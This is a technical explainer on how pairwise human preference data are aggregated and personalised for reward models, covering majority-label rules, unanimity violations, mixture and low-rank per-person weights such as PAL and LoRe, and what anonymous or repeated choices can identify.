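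Developers often replace several people's labels for a pair with the majority's choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that BTL with free scores then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes. This rule satisfies both axioms, which is partly why Xiao and colleagues recommend majority labels.

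With linear utilities, majority labels guarantee only majority consistency. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choices can violate unanimity. Sometimes no weights produce the majority's ranking, even though each person's own ranking has weights that produce it. The rule then has to reverse at least one pair, and because majority labels don't distinguish a 51 to 49 split from full agreement, it may reverse a pair on which everyone agreed.

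Their solution is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining option with the most majority wins among those that some weights can put there while keeping the places already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks first any option that most people rank first, and a winner stays first if someone moves it up their ranking.

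The rule requires the majority's choice for every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, but not complete rankings, so a developer could estimate its inputs from a sample. The number of small optimisation problems to solve grows with the square of the number of options. The rule also assumes that each person's ranking is linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that otherwise there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous pairs, and then the rule returns nothing.

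A more serious weakness is that the rule ranks only the listed options, and many different weights may fit that ranking. For our four answers, it returns S, R, Q, P. If correctness has a weight of 1, any brevity weight between −1 and 0.25 gives this ranking. With a brevity weight of −0.5, a new answer that is one point more correct and five points briefer than another gets a lower reward, though every reader would prefer it. The guarantee covers only the options people have already ranked, while a reward model mostly scores new ones.

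### Corrections to individual options

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that people's rankings are linear. They add a correction, or slack, to each option's linear score, and minimize the total slack needed for the corrected scores to agree with every unanimous preference and the majority's choices by at least a small margin η. If the majority's choices form cycles, they remove enough of those choices to break the cycles, but keep all the unanimous ones. This problem always has a solution, because the corrections alone could produce any ranking.

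Only the linear part can score new answers, and the weights that need the smallest corrections are not always the best ones. In one example, four options have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one person ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. Minimising the corrections gives the feature a negative weight, which gets four of the six pairs wrong, whereas a positive weight gets only two wrong.

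They therefore add a penalty on the linear part's own mistakes and minimise

total slack + λ × the sum over pairs of max(0, η − w · z),

where z is the preferred option's features minus the other's. The second term is zero when the weights alone rank every pair correctly by the required margin. Raising λ makes those mistakes more costly relative to slack.

The test data came from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four LLM-written statements on a topic. Each sample contained 500 groups, and each statement was represented by 768 features from a sentence encoder. The linear BTL fit reversed 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences, while the new method reversed 1.39%. The reported "16.12%" reduction is the difference in percentage points, which amounts to 92% fewer reversals.

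### How often does this happen?

Reversals of unanimous preferences were much rarer. The BTL fit reversed 2.24% of these preferences, and the new method reversed 0.44%. Nasipuri and colleagues also repeated the test with fewer features.

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, BTL | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method | All pairs reversed, BTL | All pairs reversed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
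| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 25.7% | 23.5% |
| 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 17.5% | 1.4% |

With 500 features or fewer, BTL respected unanimous preferences better than the method designed to protect them. This is probably because a pair with a 5–0 split affects the BTL loss much more than a pair with a 3–2 split, while that method penalises getting either pair wrong equally.

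These results do not show how well either method would handle new statements, because the researchers counted violations on the same pairs they used for fitting. The comparison also put BTL at a disadvantage, because the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped the BTL fit after at most 100 steps. A limit on the weights causes the unanimity violations in the example with one person, but it matters much less for the new method, which needs score differences of only 0.00001.

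We also don't know how many of the reversals come from the mechanism in the theorem. Real people's rankings may not be linear in the encoder's features, in which case there might be no weights that respect every unanimous pair. Violations fall steadily as features are added, which suggests that having too few features caused many of them.

The theorem also assumes that people rank without noise, so a reader who cares about correctness always prefers S to R, although the gap is only 5 points. If readers instead follow the BTL model with a weight of 1 per point on the feature they care about, the fit still puts P above Q. With a weight of 0.05 per point, readers choose S over R only 46% of the time, and both fitted weights are positive, so the fit puts Q above P. The problem therefore requires people to choose decisively even when the difference is small, and the unanimous difference to be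 small compared with the disputed ones. If Q were three points better than P on each feature instead of one, the original fit would rank them correctly.

Large groups rarely agree completely. The reported rates imply that even the Habermas Machine groups, which had five members each, were unanimous on only about a quarter of pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each applied to every pair. A violation would then mean that the reward model gives the higher score to a response that is worse by every principle.

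The reversal is only 0.007, but Halpern and colleagues warn that training an LLM against the reward can magnify small errors. For example, every reader thinks a new answer with 90 points for correctness and none for brevity is worse than S, but the fitted weights score it 0.36 higher. With a penalty β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of this answer against S by about 36.

Forcing the fit to score Q just above P would raise the total loss by only about 0.003, but brevity would still have a negative weight, and the new answer would still score higher than S. A better repair is to collect comparisons in which one answer is much better on both features. These would push the fit strongly toward positive weights on features that every reader likes or at least does not mind.

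## Giving each person or group separate weights

If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can keep the linear utility and drop the assumption that everyone shares one w. The options range from one extra number per person to a full set of weights for each person.

### A noise scale for each person

The smallest change keeps one set of weights but lets some people choose more consistently than others. Person i picks a over b with probability

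σ(γ_i w · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))),

where γ_i is a positive number, larger for people whose choices vary less. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use this rule with a free score for each item instead of features. One of their examples is couriers judging how hard delivery routes are, where people disagree because of experience more than taste.

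Fitting the model requires several choices from each person and alternates between improving the scores and the γ_i. Doubling every γ_i and halving every score would not change the predicted probabilities, so the analyst can set the average γ_i to 1. When two options are nearly tied, a choice by someone with γ = 2 carries four times as much information about the weights as a choice by someone with γ = 1. Xie and colleagues prove that when reliability varies, estimating it gives more precise scores in large samples than assuming everyone is equally reliable.

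Everyone in this model ranks the options in the same order, so it cannot describe one reader who prefers A to C and another who prefers C to A.

### A few types of people

A finite mixture assumes that each person belongs to one of K types, each with its own weights. Let η_k be the share of people of type k, and let z_ij be the features of the option that person i chose in comparison j minus those of the rejected one. The probability of all of person i's choices is

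Σ_k η_k Π_j σ(w_k · z_ij).

The product is inside the sum because a person's type stays the same from one choice to the next. Several choices by one person therefore give much more information about types than the same number of choices by different people.

Analysts usually fit mixtures by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating each person's type and refitting the weights. Suppose two types are equally common, with weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) on correctness and brevity, and the first type picks A over C 73% of the time and the second 27%. A reader who picks A in a single comparison has a 73% chance of being the first type, and one who picks A three times out of three has a 95% chance. EM then refits each type's weights by logistic regression, counting each reader's choices in proportion to the chance that the reader is that type, and updates the types' shares.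 The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use EM with DPO to train a separate LLM for each type. They caution that EM is sensitive to its starting point, unlike the convex fit of a single w.

### Weights drawn from a distribution

Tastes probably vary continuously, and economists often model this with a mixed logit. If f(w) is the distribution of weights in the population, the pooled choice probability is

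P(a chosen over b | x) = ∫ σ(w · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))) f(w) dw.

The analyst usually picks a family of distributions for the weights, such as the normal, and estimates the mean and spread. The choice of family can reflect what is already known about tastes. For choices between COVID-19 vaccines, *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) uses distributions that allow only negative weights on side effects, waiting time and price. It uses normal distributions, which allow both signs, for features such as the share of the population already vaccinated.

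*Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (2020) describes another method, which fixes a grid of possible weight vectors and estimates only the share of people at each point. This avoids assuming a shape for f, but even ten values for each of 12 weights would make a trillion points.

According to *MixDPO* (2026), which applies mixed logit to language models, McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model under mild conditions. It can, for example, represent the choice between the red and blue buses. Each commuter still follows Luce's rule, but those who like one bus also like the other, so across the population the new bus takes passengers mainly from the old one.

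The analyst can also use the fitted distribution f as the starting guess about a new person and update it after each choice, as in the example with two types.

### Personal weights from a few shared directions

With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix of a normal mixed logit has 8.4 million separate entries. Low-rank models avoid this by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. *LoRe* (2025) learns K directions that everyone shares, the columns of a matrix V, and gives each person K coefficients c_i. Person i's weights are w_i = V c_i, so the choice rule is

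σ((φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)) · V c_i).

Fitting separate weights on 4,096 features for each of 1,000 people would require about 4.1 million numbers. If each person's weights are instead a combination of ten shared directions, the model needs only about 51,000. The developer fits the directions, V, and everyone's coefficients together by maximum likelihood on all the choices. For a new person, the developer keeps V fixed and estimates only that person's ten coefficients, which is logistic regression with ten features.

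An individual column of V may not correspond to a meaningful preference. Mixing the columns and adjusting everyone's coefficients to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, so a developer would need further evidence to interpret a column as "likes brevity".

Some of these methods also need several people to judge answers to the same prompts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) could not use the original version of PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 people's preferences among LLM answers, because the dataset's design prevents this overlap.

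### PAL, a model with shared prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, combine low-rank weights with the idea of types. Each prototype is an imaginary reader, and each real person is a blend of the prototypes. In the version called PAL-B, the utility of answer y to prompt x for person i is

u_i(x, y) = f(y) · (c_i1 g_1(x) + … + c_iK g_K(x)).

The network f turns the answer into features, and g_k turns the prompt into prototype k's weights on those features. Reader i's weights are a blend of the prototypes' weights, with coefficients c_ik that are at least zero and add up to 1. If two prototypes have weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), a reader with coefficients 0.8 and 0.2 has weights (0.9, 0.6). A second version, PAL-A, blends ideal points instead of weights.

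Training starts from random values. For each batch of comparisons, it blends the prototypes for each person, computes the loss, and adjusts f, the prototypes and the coefficients together. For a new person, only the coefficients change.

Chen and colleagues prove that in a linear version of PAL-A, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with K instead of with the number of features D. But this requires pooling comparisons from on the order of D² people to learn the rest of the model. With 768 features, D² is about 590,000.

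They tested PAL on choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Personalised DPO, one setting per person | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| PAL, small network on frozen features | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| PAL, whole network trained | 92.8 | 91.6 |

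PAL used 10 comparisons from each new person, and with 20 it predicted new people's choices about as well as those of people in the training data. Personalised DPO treats all new people alike, so the 36-point gap mostly measures the benefit of using their answers at all. The test was also easy because the labels were artificial. One group always preferred longer summaries and the other always preferred shorter ones, so the model had to learn only one fact about each person.

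On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model trained on the same data. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same utilities. They suspect that the dataset contains little disagreement because the labelling instructions were strict and a few people supplied much of the data. To add disagreement, they put red or blue filters on images and simulated one group that liked red and another that liked blue. PAL then reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model with one set of preferences.

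A reader who cares only about correctness is not a blend of the two prototypes above, so PAL could not represent this reader correctly, no matter how many comparisons it had. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for new people who fall outside the range of the learned prototypes.

### What one choice per person can reveal

Suppose half of all readers like short answers and half like long ones, with weights of (0, 2) and (0, −2). For any two answers, the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first add up to 1, so readers overall choose each answer half the time. If each reader makes one choice, the data look exactly like choices by readers who have no preference. Chidambaram and colleagues use such a case to prove that one choice between two options per person cannot in general identify the distribution of weights, however many people take part and however varied the features.

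Adding a third option shows that the two groups differ. When choosing among A, B and C, one group usually picks A, the longest, and the other usually picks C, the shortest. B gets only 12% of the choices, but it would get 33% if nobody cared about length.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) prove that choices from three or more options can identify the whole distribution of weights in a mixed logit, even with only one choice per person. Chidambaram and colleagues list the conditions. The features must vary freely in every direction, at least over a small range around zero. People's weights must be independent of the options they see, and this may not hold on a website where users write their own prompts. Very large weights must be rare enough for the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it.

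Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows accuracy in predicting each personality's choices.

| Method | First (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Mixture, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
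| Mixture, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices from three helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to known types remained.

Choices from pairs can also be enough if we know something about the weights. When pooled, these choices depend only on how much more common each set of weights is than its exact opposite. If everyone likes correctness at least a little, no two people have opposite weights, so nothing cancels. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) proves that binary choices then identify the distribution of weights, up to scale. The proof requires features that can take any value, which rules out scores such as 0 to 3 points.

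These results do not apply to options without features. If each person's utility for each option can take any value, and each person makes only one choice, the data reveal only the average choice probability for each pair. In the coin-flip population that Gölz and colleagues constructed, a minority has strong preferences, yet every pair splits evenly. Recovering types then requires rankings of three or more options, or several answers from the same person.

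Features matter because, under a linear utility, every pair gives a new measurement of the same weights. If half of readers have weights (2, 0) on correctness and brevity and the other half have (1, 1), then as one text gains correctness and loses brevity in equal steps, the pooled rate of choosing it approaches but never exceeds 75%. With a linear utility, any reader who had a preference after the first step would become almost certain to choose accordingly after many steps, so the ceiling reflects the half of readers who are indifferent to this trade-off.

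Without linearity, the same rates could come from readers who all agree and care less about each further step. Assuming linearity therefore lets us infer disagreement from anonymous choices, but if utilities are curved, we will infer disagreement that does not exist.

Identification also assumes unlimited data. If half of people give a feature a weight of 0.5 and half give it 1.5, their pooled choice rates are close to those of a population where everyone gives it 0.9. The rates differ by less than two percentage points when the options differ by at most two units of the feature. Small errors in the rates can therefore cause large errors in the estimated distribution of weights. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) proves that even when the distribution is identified, the share of people whose weights fall below a given value is only "irregularly" identified, so we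 cannot expect the error in that share to shrink at the usual 1/√n rate.

### Several answers from the same person

An even split between two answers can mean that people form two opposed camps, or that nobody has a preference and people pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares anonymous choices with two richer kinds of data, one with repeated answers from the same person and one where people can abstain. When asked again, members of opposed camps mostly repeat their first answer, while indifferent people change theirs about half the time.

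If a person picks a with probability p, the probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. If each person answers the same question d times, we can therefore learn the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d, but nothing more about how p varies between people. With two types of people, a single pair has three unknowns, which are each type's probability of picking a and the first type's share of the population, so we need three answers per person to that question.

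Aiyer and Shao (October 2026) show that ranking options by average utility takes on the order of log(1/Δ) answers per person, where Δ is the gap in average utility. To prove the lower bound, they construct two populations that have opposite average preferences but look identical after d answers per person. The smaller Δ is, the larger d must be to tell such populations apart.

This number is a maximum, and most people can answer far fewer times. In one of Aiyer and Shao's methods, the researcher draws a random number of repeats for each person, usually one or two, and gives extra weight to the later answers of people with more repeats. In simulations with five options, people averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per task. The number of people still has to grow like 1/Δ², so halving the gap Δ requires about four times as many people.

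Response times might replace repeated comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that people follow the drift-diffusion model, in which they gather evidence at a rate proportional to the utility difference until the evidence reaches a boundary. Choices alone determine only the product of the rate and the boundary, but adding response times allows the two to be estimated separately. One timed choice per person is then enough to estimate the average weights by linear regression. Kaufmann and colleagues' data suggest that the times would first need correcting for text length.

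These methods estimate averages. Identifying one person's weights on 4,096 features without using other people's answers would still take at least 4,096 different pairs. If each person's weights are a combination of ten known directions that everyone shares, ten suitable pairs can be enough, though the person would have to answer more than ten questions because the answers are noisy.

### Tests of personalisation

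Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, simulated students who each asked a tutor 24 questions. The system answered each question in two of six teaching styles, such as proofs or worked examples, and the student picked one of the two answers. Each student had seven weights, one for each style and one for a rating of how well a style suits the question. For each new student, the system started with a mixture distribution over the student's weights, learned from earlier students, and updated it after every choice.

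On three groups of new students with new topics, this removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of styles. It achieved 54% to 57% of what the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, would have. The loss counts every question, including the early ones when the system knew little about the student. But random pairs are a weak baseline for judging personal weights, because a system that only learned which styles most students like would also beat them.

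An LLM simulated the students. As a check, two of the researchers judged which option the described students would prefer in 204 pairs. The LLM agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. This supports using the LLM to judge what a described student would like, but real students may have tastes that no short profile describes.

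Even simulations based on real disagreement can show little benefit from separate weights. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. Averaged over the four countries, the mixture predicted 73.5% of answers correctly, compared with 73.0% for one model fitted to everyone. The gain was this small even though the test matched each country with the best model in the mixture. Training a separate model for each known country raised accuracy only to 74.0%.

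A convincing test would compare personal and pooled weights on new choices by the same real people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses suitable data, including about 3,750 choices between summaries of Reddit posts from each of 40 people. It trains on half of these people and adapts to the others using 50 choices from each. Such long records are rare, and the 1,287 people from PRISM in the same study had only about six conversations each.

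The large gains in PAL's experiments came from disagreement that the researchers built in, and its results on real image votes did not depend on personal weights. Personal weights are clearly worthwhile when people disagree strongly in a few known ways. For ordinary chatbot answers, a developer should check that personal weights beat a good pooled fit before asking every new user for 20 or 50 comparisons.

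### One answer for everyone, and answers that depend on the menu

A public health notice has to be the same for everyone, and a chatbot may not know who is asking. In such cases, personal weights are better inputs for a compromise, but someone still has to choose the rule for reaching it. If the goal is to maximize average utility, the calculation is easy with a low-rank model, because the average weights are V times the average of the c_i.

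Avoiding separate reward models is harder. Shirali and colleagues propose a partial correction to DPO that needs only two comparisons from each labeller. It uses these to estimate how much utility differences vary between people, then adjusts the loss because this variation pulls pooled choice probabilities towards one half. They also prove that, even if every type of person labels every pair, a DPO-style loss guaranteed to find the best policy for average utility can learn only from pairs on which all types agree.

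Chidambaram and colleagues instead limit the worst-off group's regret, the reward it loses compared with a model trained for that group alone. In the poll experiment, their method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. But comparing regret across groups, like averaging their utilities, requires treating each group's noise as a common unit.

Personal weights also cannot represent choices that depend on which alternatives are shown, because each person still has one score per option. Suppose two readers both judge each pair of answers only by the largest difference between them. We show the first reader E and F, and conclude that E is better by 3. We show the second reader two other pairs, in which F beats G by 1.5 and G beats E by 1.5, and conclude that F is better than E by 3. A model with personal weights would assign the two readers opposite tastes, even though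 they judge answers in the same way.
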